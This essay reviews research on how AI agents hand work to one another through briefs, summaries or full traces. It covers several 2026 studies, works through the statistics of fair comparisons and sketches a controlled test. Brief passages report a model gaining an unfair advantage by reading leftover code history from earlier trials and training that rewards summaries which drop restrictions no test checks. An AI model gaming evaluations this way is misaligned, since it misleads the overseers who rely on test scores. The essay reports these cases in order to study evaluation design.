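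This result may not contradict Factory's conclusion, even though the method with the most prescribed sections lost. Composer's published example has headings for the goal, the work done, the errors and the remaining problems, so training may have taught it to write these sections without being told to. The comparison also changes the training, the prompt and the summary's length together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of prescribing sections.

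Because the reward depends on the final result, the model learns to include in its summaries whatever helps it pass the tests. If no test checks the billing table, a summary that drops the restriction earns the same reward as one that keeps it, and perhaps a higher one if the restriction makes the work harder. Training could therefore improve task completion without making summaries any more likely to keep such restrictions.

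### Facts spread across several agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment that changed which agents had which information, without using a summary or brief. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts that all four agents had pointed to the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts of their own that should have been enough to identify the right one. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the choice and voted.

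A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other Claude models. Those weaker groups did worse than a coin toss because the evidence they shared was misleading.

A group of agents can have all the information it needs and still decide wrongly. Anthropic compares this with groups of people, in which someone either never mentions a decisive fact or doesn't press it once the others seem to agree. The voting results don't distinguish these two failures, but counting how often the decisive fact came up in the discussion would show whether agents failed to pass it on or the others ignored it.

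The agents in the experiment were equals, and none of them wrote a brief. An orchestrator that has read the whole conversation is more like Anthropic's single agent than like any member of the group. It might still write a bad brief, but not because the facts were scattered among several agents. The experiment is more relevant to what subagents report back, because a subagent has to recognize that a detail it found matters to another agent. Cognition's child agents often failed to share such discoveries.

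*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tests what those reports should contain. In its system, a subagent's message to the orchestrator has three parts: the state of the work, a request for a change of direction, and evidence for it from tool outputs. On GAIA2, a benchmark for AI assistants, removing any one part lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so more runs could change the ranking. But the result for evidence also makes sense in the migration, where a bare report of success would hide the converted billing table.

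### Changing what a subagent starts with

ServiceNow, which makes business process software, directly compared passing full records between agents with passing summaries. In *AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025), specialist agents worked through two office procedures, handling requests for time off and routing customer requests. Depending on the setting, each agent saw either every earlier tool call and response from the other agents or only a final summary from each. The researchers ran each procedure's 60 requests eight times with six models. A run succeeded only if it used the right tools and inputs and reached the right final decision.

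The choice between full records and summaries had "minimal impact" on the scores. This is a little surprising, because ServiceNow had deliberately made the records long and messy, with knowledge-base articles of several thousand words. Summaries could have left out useful details, and full records could have distracted the agents. Both may have happened and canceled out, or neither may have mattered much.

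Low scores make small effects hard to see. The best result on customer routing was 35.3%, and most models scored in single digits. On the simpler procedure, GPT-4.1 did slightly better with full records when it worked under an orchestrator, but no pattern held for all models.

ServiceNow's agents also didn't depend on the handoff for their instructions, because the researchers had already written directions for each agent's part of the procedure into its prompt. The handoff only had to carry facts, such as how many days of leave an employee had left. Like Carlini's compiler project, the study therefore doesn't show much about how well a brief works when it has to carry the instructions itself.

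The closest test of an orchestrator's brief is in Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, by researchers at the company DeepWisdom and several universities. Their orchestrator never does any of the work itself. For each subtask it creates a subagent by choosing four things: an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model. The researchers changed only the context and left the subagents' model, tools and system prompt alone. If $i$ is the instruction, $T$ the orchestrator's own history and $c$ a selection that the orchestrator makes from it, the three settings were

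$$f_1(T) = i, \qquad f_2(T) = (i, T), \qquad f_3(T) = (i, c)$$

The test compares a short brief ($f_1$), a longer brief that includes background ($f_3$), and a short brief with the full history attached.

The tasks were 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires search, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Ruan and colleagues give percentages for each difficulty level. These fit only one division of the 50 questions, into 19, 27 and 4, so it is possible to calculate how many the system solved.

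| Subagent receives | Level 1 (of 19) | Level 2 (of 27) | Level 3 (of 4) | Total | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 86% |
| Instruction and full history | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 84% |
| Instruction and selected context | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 (92%) | 96% |

Two of the published averages don't match the underlying scores. Correcting them doesn't change the order of the results, but it reduces the advantage of selected context from 10 or 12 points to 8, which is four questions. Even if the system with selected context solved the same 42 questions as one of the others plus four more, chance alone would give all four to the same system about one time in eight.

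Ruan and colleagues explain that bare instructions leave out important details from earlier steps, while the full history brings in irrelevant material. Both explanations are reasonable, but the system solved the same number of questions in both settings, and they don't report how many failures had either cause. The orchestrator also never does the searching itself. It receives reports from its subagents, with a short summary, any files and any error messages. A subagent given the "full history" therefore gets these reports, which should be far shorter and cleaner than the trace of an agent that had done the work.

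A bare instruction may also have been at a disadvantage if the orchestrator wrote it to go with selected context, because removing that context would leave it incomplete. An orchestrator that had been told the instruction must stand alone might have included the missing details.

With those reservations, the result is mildly encouraging for briefs. In a test that changed little else, an orchestrator that chose what to pass on did at least as well as one that passed on everything. But a GAIA task, like a BrowseComp one, is a single question with no later conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an orchestrator that chose what to pass on would have included the billing restriction.

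LangChain's software now lets developers make a similar switch with one setting. In *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*, Bengre and Curme (2026) explain that a subagent can either start from a fork of the supervisor's conversation or be "isolated" and get only the task description. They recommend a fork for an agent that continues work already in progress or saves the user's preferences for later. They recommend isolation for a reviewer, for much the same reason as Cognition, and for a researcher whose question makes sense without the conversation.

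Like Anthropic, Bengre and Curme argue that forking can be cheaper, but they publish no times, costs or success rates for either mode. Their example suggests that changing only the mode wouldn't be a fair test. In it, the supervisor tells a forked subagent to "Update the retry logic based on the timeout issue we identified". An isolated subagent couldn't tell which issue that was, so the supervisor would have to write it a different brief.

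## What do the reports omit, and what would a controlled test require?

Much of the handoff advice described so far comes from six company reports. They differ a good deal in what the companies changed and what they published.

| Report | What varied | What stayed the same | Outcome | Tasks | Scores | Costs | Handoff messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (research system) | One agent, or an orchestrator with subagents | Test questions, main model | Score on an internal evaluation | Not given | Relative gain | Average token multiples | One short example |
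| Fu-Hinthorn | Three changes to the supervisor, made together | Model, tasks | Task score | 100 | In charts | Tokens, in charts | None, but the code is public |
| Factory | Compression method | History before compression | Answers to questions about the history | Hundreds of compression points | Yes | Share of text removed | None, only sample answers |
| Cassano and Rush | Training, prompt and length of summaries | Tasks, point of compaction | Error due to compaction | Not given | Relative change | Length of summaries | One example |
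| Yan (code reviewer) | Whether the reviewer shared the coding agent's context | Not given | Bugs found per pull request | Not given | For one design | None | None |
| Lin (browser) | Team design, models, instructions | General goal | Code and commits | One main project | Output totals | "Trillions" of tokens | Described only |

The studies from Amazon, ServiceNow and DeepWisdom came closer to experiments, and each gave the number of tasks and the success rates.

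### What the gaps prevent readers from concluding

None of the six reports includes a trace together with the brief or summary that an agent wrote from it. When a subagent goes wrong, readers can't tell whether the brief left out a detail, the subagent ignored that detail, or nobody had decided it. A fuller brief would help only in the first case.

The companies probably have the records. Cursor logged its agents' messages. When users complained that Anthropic's agents missed obvious information, its engineers couldn't see why, so they added full tracing. Privacy makes such records harder to publish. Anthropic avoids reading individual conversations even in its routine monitoring. Factory avoided this problem by using sessions from customers who had joined a research program, but it didn't publish the summaries.

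The companies are fairly open about designs that failed but give almost no success rates for them, so a reader can't tell whether an abandoned design was hopeless or only slightly worse, or how hard anyone tried to make it work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends recording how many configurations each design went through, because a design with hundreds of prompt revisions may beat one with none for that reason alone. Jarmak also recommends keeping some tasks out of development entirely. Anthropic improved its prompts by testing them on sample queries, but doesn't say whether the 90.2% came from questions kept out of that testing.

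No company in the table reported how much its result varied between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this for coding agents by running each of twelve configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points, and setting the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, didn't reduce it. The same randomness would give a standard deviation of about 3.4 points on 100 similar tasks and about 7.5 points on 20.

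Very small differences can make two runs diverge. In one pair of runs, a model reasoned identically for 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The two runs began with different searches, and only one fixed the bug. Two briefs differ by far more than a word, so single runs from each would diverge even if the briefs were equally good. Jarmak gives an example in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks, mostly because of one task. After three runs of each, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035 and the difference on that task had vanished.

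Companies also changed several things at once. Between its first attempts at a browser and its final system, Cursor switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's models, rewrote its instructions and redesigned the team of agents. According to Lin, it also split the code into many self-contained packages in a later run, after which the agents spent far less time waiting for code to compile and throughput rose severalfold. Someone who compared only the throughput of the early and late systems might have credited the planners with that gain.

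Each company also sells products related to what it tested. This may affect which measurements it publishes, even if those measurements are accurate, so readers can't treat the published results as a fair sample of what the company found. There is some evidence of candor, since Yan reported that Cognition's own SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough for the smart-friend design, and Anthropic, which charges developers by the token, has advised them to use fewer subagents.

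Finally, newer models have replaced most of those in the reports, and the best design can depend on the model. Bogavelli and colleagues compared 18 configurations and found that which ones worked best depended strongly on the model. Cursor found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for coding. A rule about briefs that GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4 needed in 2025 may now be unnecessary or even harmful. LangChain's results are the easiest to recheck because its code is public.

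### How many tasks a comparison needs

The arithmetic supports Anthropic's view that about 20 queries can reveal a rise from 30% to 80%. With 20 queries per design, successes would rise from 6 to 16, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 comparisons. The size of the gain would still be quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23 to 77 percentage points.

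A rise from 50% to 55% is a difference of one query in 20, which nobody could distinguish from luck. The number of tasks that would be enough follows from the standard errors in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which Anthropic published seven months before its report on the research system. If the two designs have true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and each runs on its own set of $n$ independent tasks, then

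$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 50% and 55%, the formula gives

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.2500 + 0.2475}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

So each design needs about 1,560 tasks.

Running both designs on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because some tasks are hard for both and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. If the two sets of results have a correlation of $\rho$, the test needs about $1{,}560 \times (1-\rho)$ tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, the value in one of Miller's worked examples, that is about 780 tasks, each attempted by both designs.

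Amazon's test of payload referencing used too few scenarios to establish that the feature helps, though it probably does. The system succeeded in 27 of 30 scenarios with the feature on and 22 with it off. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of 36. Since both versions ran the same scenarios, it is better to compare only those where one version succeeded and the other failed. In the case most favorable to the feature, there were five such scenarios, and the version with the feature on succeeded in all of them. If the feature had no effect, one version or the other would succeed in all five by chance one time in 16.

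Repeated runs also reduce the number of tasks needed. Miller separates the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of tasks and a part that comes from randomness between runs. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the handoff's effect across tasks, $v$ the average variance between runs on one task, $K$ the number of runs of each design on each task, and $d$ the difference to detect. Then

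$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(\tau^2 + 2v/K)}{d^2}$$

In another of Miller's examples, the chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, and $v$ is 1/6. Suppose the effect of the handoff also varies between tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Detecting an average difference of 5 points would then take about 1,170 tasks with one run each, or 230 tasks with ten runs each. Further runs would reduce the number of tasks by less and less, and it would never fall below about 125.

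These figures assume that the tasks are independent. Factory asked four questions at each compression point and took many points from real sessions, so its answers came in related groups. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test where many questions shared a passage. Factory published no standard errors, but it says its lead held for short and long sessions and for different types of task, which is some evidence against luck. Even published standard errors may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate them by 40 to 60%.

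### A test for an orchestrator with parallel workers

A sufficient test could use the migration and a few hundred tasks like it. In each one, the user makes several decisions over a conversation, some of which affect only certain workers. The researchers first list the facts and instructions each worker needs and write a reference solution to prove that the task is possible. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, recommends reference solutions and tasks clear enough for two experts to agree on whether an agent passed. It also recommends testing both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it shouldn't. Some of the migrations should therefore have no restriction on billing, or one that the user later lifts, because otherwise a worker that avoided every sensitive table would appear to follow instructions perfectly.

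The orchestrator works on each task up to the moment of delegation. The researchers then save the conversation, the files, the tools and the orchestrator's division of the work among, say, four workers. Every design starts from this point and uses the same division. If $a_j$ is the line that assigns worker $j$ its part, the four messages are:

- full trace: $(T, a_j)$
- brief: $b_j$
- structured brief: $s_j$, written under fixed headings, such as the objective, the decisions already made and anything the user has ruled out
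- brief with files: $(b_j, p)$, where $p$ points to the saved trace

The plain brief and the brief with files use the same text, so they differ only in access to the files. The orchestrator should write $b_j$ to stand alone, and should write several versions from each trace. With only one version, an unlucky omission would make the design look worse however many times the workers ran. KC and Budathoki also kept the work fixed and changed only the message, but they studied a single successor taking over a task.

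Each run needs to start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier trials. A worker whose brief omitted the billing restriction could find it the same way, which would make the brief look better than it was.

The budget has to cover the whole team. If four workers each receive a trace of 100,000 tokens, they use 400,000 tokens just to read it once, while four briefs of 1,000 tokens take about 8,000 to write and read. Under a limit of a million tokens, reading the full trace would use 40% of the team's budget before any work began. The gap in money could be much smaller, because stored text is cheap to reread. Researchers should run the comparison at equal tokens and again at equal cost, and report what each design used, because the budget-matched studies found that equal limits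 don't guarantee equal use.

The researchers also need to log whether workers open the files. Jarmak describes a task that seemed ideal for testing a search tool, but an agent worked on it for 41 turns without using the tool. Jarmak removed the task from the comparison and advises setting the rule for such removals before seeing any results. In a test of the brief with files, though, runs in which the worker never opens the files should stay in the main result, because this is one of the main ways the design can fail. The researchers should report a separate figure for runs in which the worker did open them.

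Each run then gets three scores:

- Retention: graders mark each item on the researchers' list as intact, weakened or missing in the message. A model can do most of this if people check a sample of its marks and it can answer "unknown".
- Compliance: Anthropic generally prefers grading what an agent produced to grading the steps it took, because agents often find valid routes that nobody expected. But the final state alone would miss a worker that converted the billing table and then changed it back, so graders also need the log.
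- Outcome: the researchers should test the database before and after the orchestrator combines the work, because the orchestrator may repair a worker's mistake.

An agent can score worse on compliance while getting a better outcome for the user. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, and the test counted this as a failure.

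With parallel workers, the compliance score should also measure how often the whole team obeys a rule. If a rule binds all four workers, such as a ban on deleting backups, and each one obeys it 98% of the time, at least one will break it in about 8% of runs.

A controlled test would also require someone to read a good sample of the runs, because a faulty grader can affect scores more than any handoff does. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. It scored 95% after an Anthropic researcher corrected the grading and some unclear tasks, and used less restrictive software around the model.

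At the earlier estimate of 230 tasks with ten runs each, testing four designs would take 9,200 team runs. Cognition reported a cost of $2.68 for a typical benchmark task on one strong model, and at that price the runs would cost about $25,000. Teams of four would cost more, perhaps several times as much. This is a lot for an academic group but not for a company that spent nearly $20,000 on a demonstration compiler. Four designs allow six pairwise comparisons, and one of them may look significant by chance, so the researchers should name the most important comparison in advance.

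### The case for the engineering reports

None of these companies claims to have run such an experiment. Anthropic offers lessons from building a product, and Lin describes a research project that began as a side project. These accounts still help an engineer decide how to write a brief, and a mistake is usually easy to reverse.

Small tests are often enough for the decisions engineers make. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures and says that more mature agents may need larger tests to detect smaller effects, which agrees with the calculations above. Some problems, such as many agents running the same disruptive command, are so widespread that they hardly need a test. Lin found that any major fault in Cursor's system tended to recur across many agents and tool calls.

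Internal tasks may also resemble real use better than public benchmarks do. Fu-Hinthorn calls LangChain's public benchmark tasks a best case because they needed very little coordination. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was unimpressed by Opus 4.5 at first because its short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer work. Public benchmarks don't reliably have better statistics either. According to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), many of them give results from one run per agent, without confidence intervals.

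The defense is weaker for rare failures, which include many lost instructions. Suppose a team tests its briefs on 20 tasks and no restriction is lost. The true loss rate could still be as high as 14%, or one in seven. Monitoring a live product helps when users complain, but a finance team might not notice a converted billing table for weeks.

Companies could reduce this uncertainty without running a new experiment. If Cursor or Anthropic compared 100 randomly chosen briefs with the traces behind them and published how many omitted an instruction, readers would know the rate to within about ten percentage points.

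## When only the handoff changes, does a full trace beat a summary?

Three studies from 2026 come close to this kind of controlled test, although they examine takeovers instead of delegation. In each, one agent does part of a task, and other agents continue from the same point with different records of the earlier work. In the two coding studies, success rates with full traces and with summaries were usually within about five percentage points of each other, and neither was always higher. The full trace had a larger advantage in the third study, where the receiving agent had to keep track of earlier decisions and completed actions.

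### Taking over an interrupted coding task

For *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki chose 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all rated as taking a person 15 minutes to four hours. An agent running the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B started each task. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 handoff points.

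Every receiver started with the same half-finished code and the original bug report. It also got one of four handoffs:

- code only: no account of the earlier work
- raw trace: the log of commands, outputs and edits up to the interruption
- summary notes: a free-form account that the first model wrote from its log
- structured notes: a form with fixed fields, some filled in by software (such as the changed files and the last test command) and some by the model (such as what was still uncertain and what to do next)

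The receivers were the same Qwen model, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2. Each ran once in every condition, for 2,172 runs. KC and Budathoki measured effort in agent events, where an event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

| Receiver | Measure | Code only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
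| Qwen | Median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma | Solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Gemma | Median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral | Solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| Devstral | Median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |

The clearest benefit of a fuller handoff was less repeated work. The trace cut the median number of events by 57% to 59%, and the notes cut it by 20% to 46%. Receivers with any of the three records also read 42% to 63% fewer tokens over the whole run, because they took fewer steps. Qwen read fewer tokens with summary notes (about 602,000) than with the trace (about 811,000), while Devstral read fewer with the trace (1.66 million) than with the notes (2.30 million). These totals exclude the tokens the first model used to write the notes.

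The effect on success was less consistent. Compared with code only, the raw trace raised the solved rate by 6.1 points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Both kinds of notes raised Devstral's rate by about 10 points, but their gains for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be chance. KC and Budathoki made nine of these comparisons without correcting for their number. The simplest correction, dividing the usual 5% threshold by nine, would leave only Devstral's three gains significant.

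None of those nine comparisons compares the trace with the summary directly. Calculated from the published rates, the trace led the summary by 2 of 181 handoff points with Qwen, 9 with Gemma and 10 with Devstral. Because it led with all three models, the trace probably helped a little. But up to three handoff points come from the same bug, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 181 independent cases.

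The solved rates also combine fixing a bug with preserving an existing fix. At 61 of the handoff points, the first agent had already fixed the bug, and the receiver only had to leave the fix alone. With code only, Devstral ended up with a failing solution at 14 of those points, compared with one when it had summary notes. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra successes that summary notes brought Devstral.

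At 110 other points, the bug still needed fixing. Devstral fixed 15 of these with code only, 18 with summary notes, 23 with structured notes and 27 with the trace. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of notes than with code only. Qwen did best with summary notes, but fixed only one more than with the trace. The notes were therefore less useful for unfinished work than the overall rates suggest.

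The largest gains came after a failed test and an attempted repair, when Devstral's solved rate rose from 19.4% with the code alone to 38.7% with either the trace or the summary. The code shows what the first agent changed, but not why or which test had failed.

Individual cases show why no format always won. Only the receiver with the raw trace succeeded on one bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, while only the receiver with structured notes succeeded on another. Those notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the first agent's fix. On a bug in pytest, a testing tool, the trace and the free-form summary both led to a fix, but the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed.

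Each condition was run only once, so some of these differences may be luck. KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the Qwen takeovers three times each and again found 43% to 59% fewer events with a fuller handoff. They also let Gemma and Devstral do the first part of the work, and the trace reduced events in all nine pairings of first and second model. The saving in effort is therefore well supported, but the effect on success is more doubtful.

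### Switching between a weaker and a stronger model

The models in *Handoff Debt* are all fairly small. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz and colleagues at Amazon Web Services examined handoffs between models that differ much more in ability and price. A user might start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when it struggles, or let the strong model do the difficult part and leave the rest to the cheap one. They tested both directions with two pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

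Ganz and colleagues used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and switched models at seven different points. The latest switch came at the median length of the first model's complete runs on tasks of the same difficulty, so about half of those runs ended before that point. With two directions and four types of handoff, each pair of models had 56 configurations. Including runs where each model worked alone, the total was 58,000 runs. No handoff occurred if the first model finished before the switch, so they compared the four types only on tasks where the switch happened under all of them.

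The receiver always kept the original task and the edited files. It also got either the full trace, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary it wrote itself after reading the trace, or only a message that an earlier agent had worked on the task.

To put both pairs on one scale, Ganz and colleagues calculated how much of the stronger model's advantage each handoff recovered. If $R_w$ and $R_s$ are the success rates of the weaker and stronger models working alone, and $R_h$ is the rate with the handoff, then

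$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{R_h - R_w}{R_s - R_w}$$

On the tasks where Sol took over from Luna, Luna alone solved 58.7% and Sol alone 83.7%. When Sol took over without Luna's trace, it solved 79.7%:

$$100 \times \frac{79.7 - 58.7}{83.7 - 58.7} = 100 \times \frac{21}{25} = 84\%$$

So the switch gained 84% of what the user would have gained by using Sol from the start. The published figures are averages of the recovery at each of the seven switch points, so applying the formula to the average success rates can give a slightly different answer. For Luna's full trace, it gives 35% rather than the published 36%.

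| What the receiver got | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No trace | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

Dropping the weaker model's trace raised the success rates of the stronger models, Opus by 3.1 points and Sol by 12.2. Haiku and Luna, the weaker models, did worse without the stronger model's trace, by 4.7 and 5.6 points. None of the four 95% confidence intervals includes zero.

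The choice between the full trace and a summary mattered much less. When Opus took over from Haiku, Haiku's summary beat its full trace by 2.5 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 4.2. When Sol took over from Luna, the summary led by 1.3 points, but the interval of −1.7 to 4.3 includes zero. The summary was 1.2 points ahead of the trace when Haiku took over from Opus, and 1.1 points behind when Luna took over from Sol.

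A strong model may do worse with a weak model's trace because it follows the weak model's wrong turns. To test whether a warning would help, Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had done the earlier work. Recovery rose from 48% to 55%, still below the 64% that Opus reached without the trace.

The half-finished code probably did some harm too. A stronger model that starts from scratch recovers 100% by definition, but Opus and Sol recovered less even when they received only the edited files. For the Claude pair, restarting would also have been cheaper than passing on the full trace. With Haiku's full trace, Opus solved 69.2% of tasks at $1.61 per task. Restarting with Opus would have solved 79.2% at $0.90 per task, including the cost of Haiku's discarded work. With Haiku's summary, the cost was $0.75. The full trace was expensive mainly because Opus had to process it again at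 every step.

Dropping a stronger model's trace raised costs for a different reason. Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps without Opus's trace as with its summary, and Luna took twice as many without Sol's. The extra steps look like the repeated work that KC and Budathoki measured.

Outside coding, Ganz and colleagues tested only the full trace. One test used 535 tasks in which the user reveals the requirements over several turns, as in the database migration. Opus recovered 86% when it took over these tasks from Haiku, compared with 47% in coding. No model can solve such a task before the last requirement arrives, so less depends on what the first model did. On 200 BrowseComp questions, Sol recovered 95.8% when it took over from Luna, and it needed about three fewer steps than when it started afresh, so Luna's search results were evidently useful. But neither test shows whether the full trace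 was the best handoff, because neither compared it with a summary or with no trace.

Both coding studies use SWE-bench Verified, which has known flaws. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. All four handoffs faced the same tests, so these flaws matter less for comparing handoffs than for judging a model's ability, but they could still hide differences between handoffs. A receiver that has memorized the fix can solve the task with little help from the handoff, and no handoff can help when the test rejects a correct solution.

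### Keeping track of what has already been settled

In *Handoff Debt* and *The Handoff Tax*, the bug report told the receiver what to do, whatever else the handoff left out. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, introduced a benchmark, HSC-Bench, for cases in which the history contains decisions the receiver has to respect. Its main part has 739 synthetic tasks of three kinds:

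- conversations (205 tasks): for example, the user settles on a plan and later changes the region it covers, and the receiver must keep the plan but use the new region
- tool use (386 tasks): for example, an agent has already updated the address on an order, and the receiver must report this without updating it again
- file work (148 tasks): the receiver reports on a coding job, including failed attempts and files that nobody may edit, but doesn't change any code

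GPT-5 did the first part of each task. GPT-4.1 then condensed the history into a prose summary and a "structured state" listing the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. A third short handoff was the end of the transcript. All three had the same number of tokens for a given task, but Li and colleagues padded short summaries with blank space to reach that number, so the prose summaries often held less text than the structured state. They checked each result against 8 to 17 requirements and counted a task as complete only if the result met all of them.

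| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| End of the transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| Target state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

The full history beat the prose summary by 15 points, the largest lead for a full trace in the three studies. It also beat the structured state for all six receiving models, by 2 to 11 points. The prose summary did slightly worse than the last part of the transcript, which required no model to produce.

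This comparison was somewhat unfair to the prose summaries. The length limit cut off 284 of the 739 summaries. For the file-work tasks, GPT-4.1 also had the names of the fields the receiver would have to fill in, but only when writing the structured state. On the 429 tasks with neither problem, the structured state still met more requirements on average, but its lead fell from 5.4 points to 3.0. On 97 tasks where padding made up no more than a fifth of the summary, the lead was 4.1 points, so padding probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

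The choice of tasks also favored the full history. Li and colleagues started with 1,130 candidates and kept those on which a model did well with enough context and less well with only part of it. That suits a benchmark about using earlier work, but it means the 15-point lead isn't an estimate for ordinary tasks, many of which may not depend on the history.

The structured state's advantage over the end of the transcript also depended on the grading. Under the main rules, it raised the completion rate for all six receivers, by 7 to 12 points. When Li and colleagues also required the receiver to report the order's status correctly in one more field, GPT-5.4 kept most of its gain, but the other five did worse with the structured state than with the end of the transcript. Only one of those five losses was clearly more than chance.

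The "target state" handoff gave the receiver the facts its answer should contain. With it, GPT-5.4's completion rate was 27 points higher than with the full history. The full history contained enough to work out those facts, so on many tasks the receiver had a complete record and still failed to work out what was current. Even with the target state, GPT-5.4 missed at least one requirement on about 15% of tasks.

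In a few cases, a receiver repeated an action after reading that it was complete. In one order task, both short handoffs made clear that the address update had succeeded and only a report remained. With the structured state, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the order and wrote the report, while Qwen 3.5 Plus updated the address again and stopped without reporting. Qwen did submit a report when it had the end of the transcript instead of the structured state. DeepSeek V3.2 also repeated the update.

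Such repeats were rare. Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which both handoffs stated the completed update and the address. Across six receivers, the 114 runs with the structured state included only the two repeats above, and the 114 with the transcript included none. In all 2,316 runs of the tool tasks, receivers repeated a successful update 18 times with the structured state and 12 times with the transcript.

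Updating an address twice does little harm, but paying an invoice twice would. In those two runs, compliance failed even though retention was perfect, so a longer handoff might not have helped. A check in the order system that blocked a second update would have helped.

### Who wrote the trace, who reads it and what remains

The table compares the full trace with a summary in all three studies. For the Amazon study, the summary is the one the first model wrote.

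| First model to second | Task | Success with full trace | Success with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Qwen | Fix a bug | 52.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen to Gemma | Fix a bug | 49.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen to Devstral | Fix a bug | 49.2% | 43.6% |
| Haiku to Opus | Fix a bug | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| Luna to Sol | Fix a bug | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| Opus to Haiku | Fix a bug | 65.6% | 66.8% |
| Sol to Luna | Fix a bug | 81.0% | 79.8% |
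| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | Continue from earlier decisions | 57.9% | 42.8% |

The success rates aren't comparable between studies because the studies used different tasks and graded them differently. Within each row, though, the tasks and the receiver are the same.

The first two studies seem to conflict on whether a receiver needs any account of the earlier work. KC and Budathoki's receivers did better with a trace than with code only, while Opus and Sol did better without one. The difference in ability between sender and receiver probably explains this. Haiku's mistaken theory about a bug can mislead Opus, which might have found the right explanation alone. Luna has more to gain from Sol's theory. Qwen, Gemma and Devstral are closer in ability, and their traces mostly saved the next agent some work.

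How much a trace helps depends on which model reads it, even when the same model wrote it. Qwen's traces raised Devstral's solved rate by more than twice as much as they raised Qwen's own. Cognition's "smart friend" may face the same risk as Opus and Sol, but Cognition's clean-context reviewer avoids that risk because it doesn't read the trace.

The remaining work may matter most, because the receiving agent can recover some kinds of missing information but not others. It can learn why a date conversion failed by running it again and reading the error, but it can't learn about the billing restriction from the database, however capable it is. The coding studies mainly test recoverable information, while HSC-Bench tests more of the unrecoverable kind.

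This suggests passing on every user message word for word and leaving out or summarizing the agent's own attempts, which none of the three studies tried. In the migration, Opus would then have the billing restriction without Haiku's theories about the date format. The Amazon version without a trace is close to this, but each of its coding tasks had only one user message to keep.

### From takeovers to parallel workers

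A developer briefing four parallel workers can apply these results only with care. In a takeover, one receiver gets the whole remaining job and works alone. A brief to a parallel worker also has to state which part is the worker's and which decisions the others will rely on. Afterwards, the orchestrator has to combine the workers' outputs.

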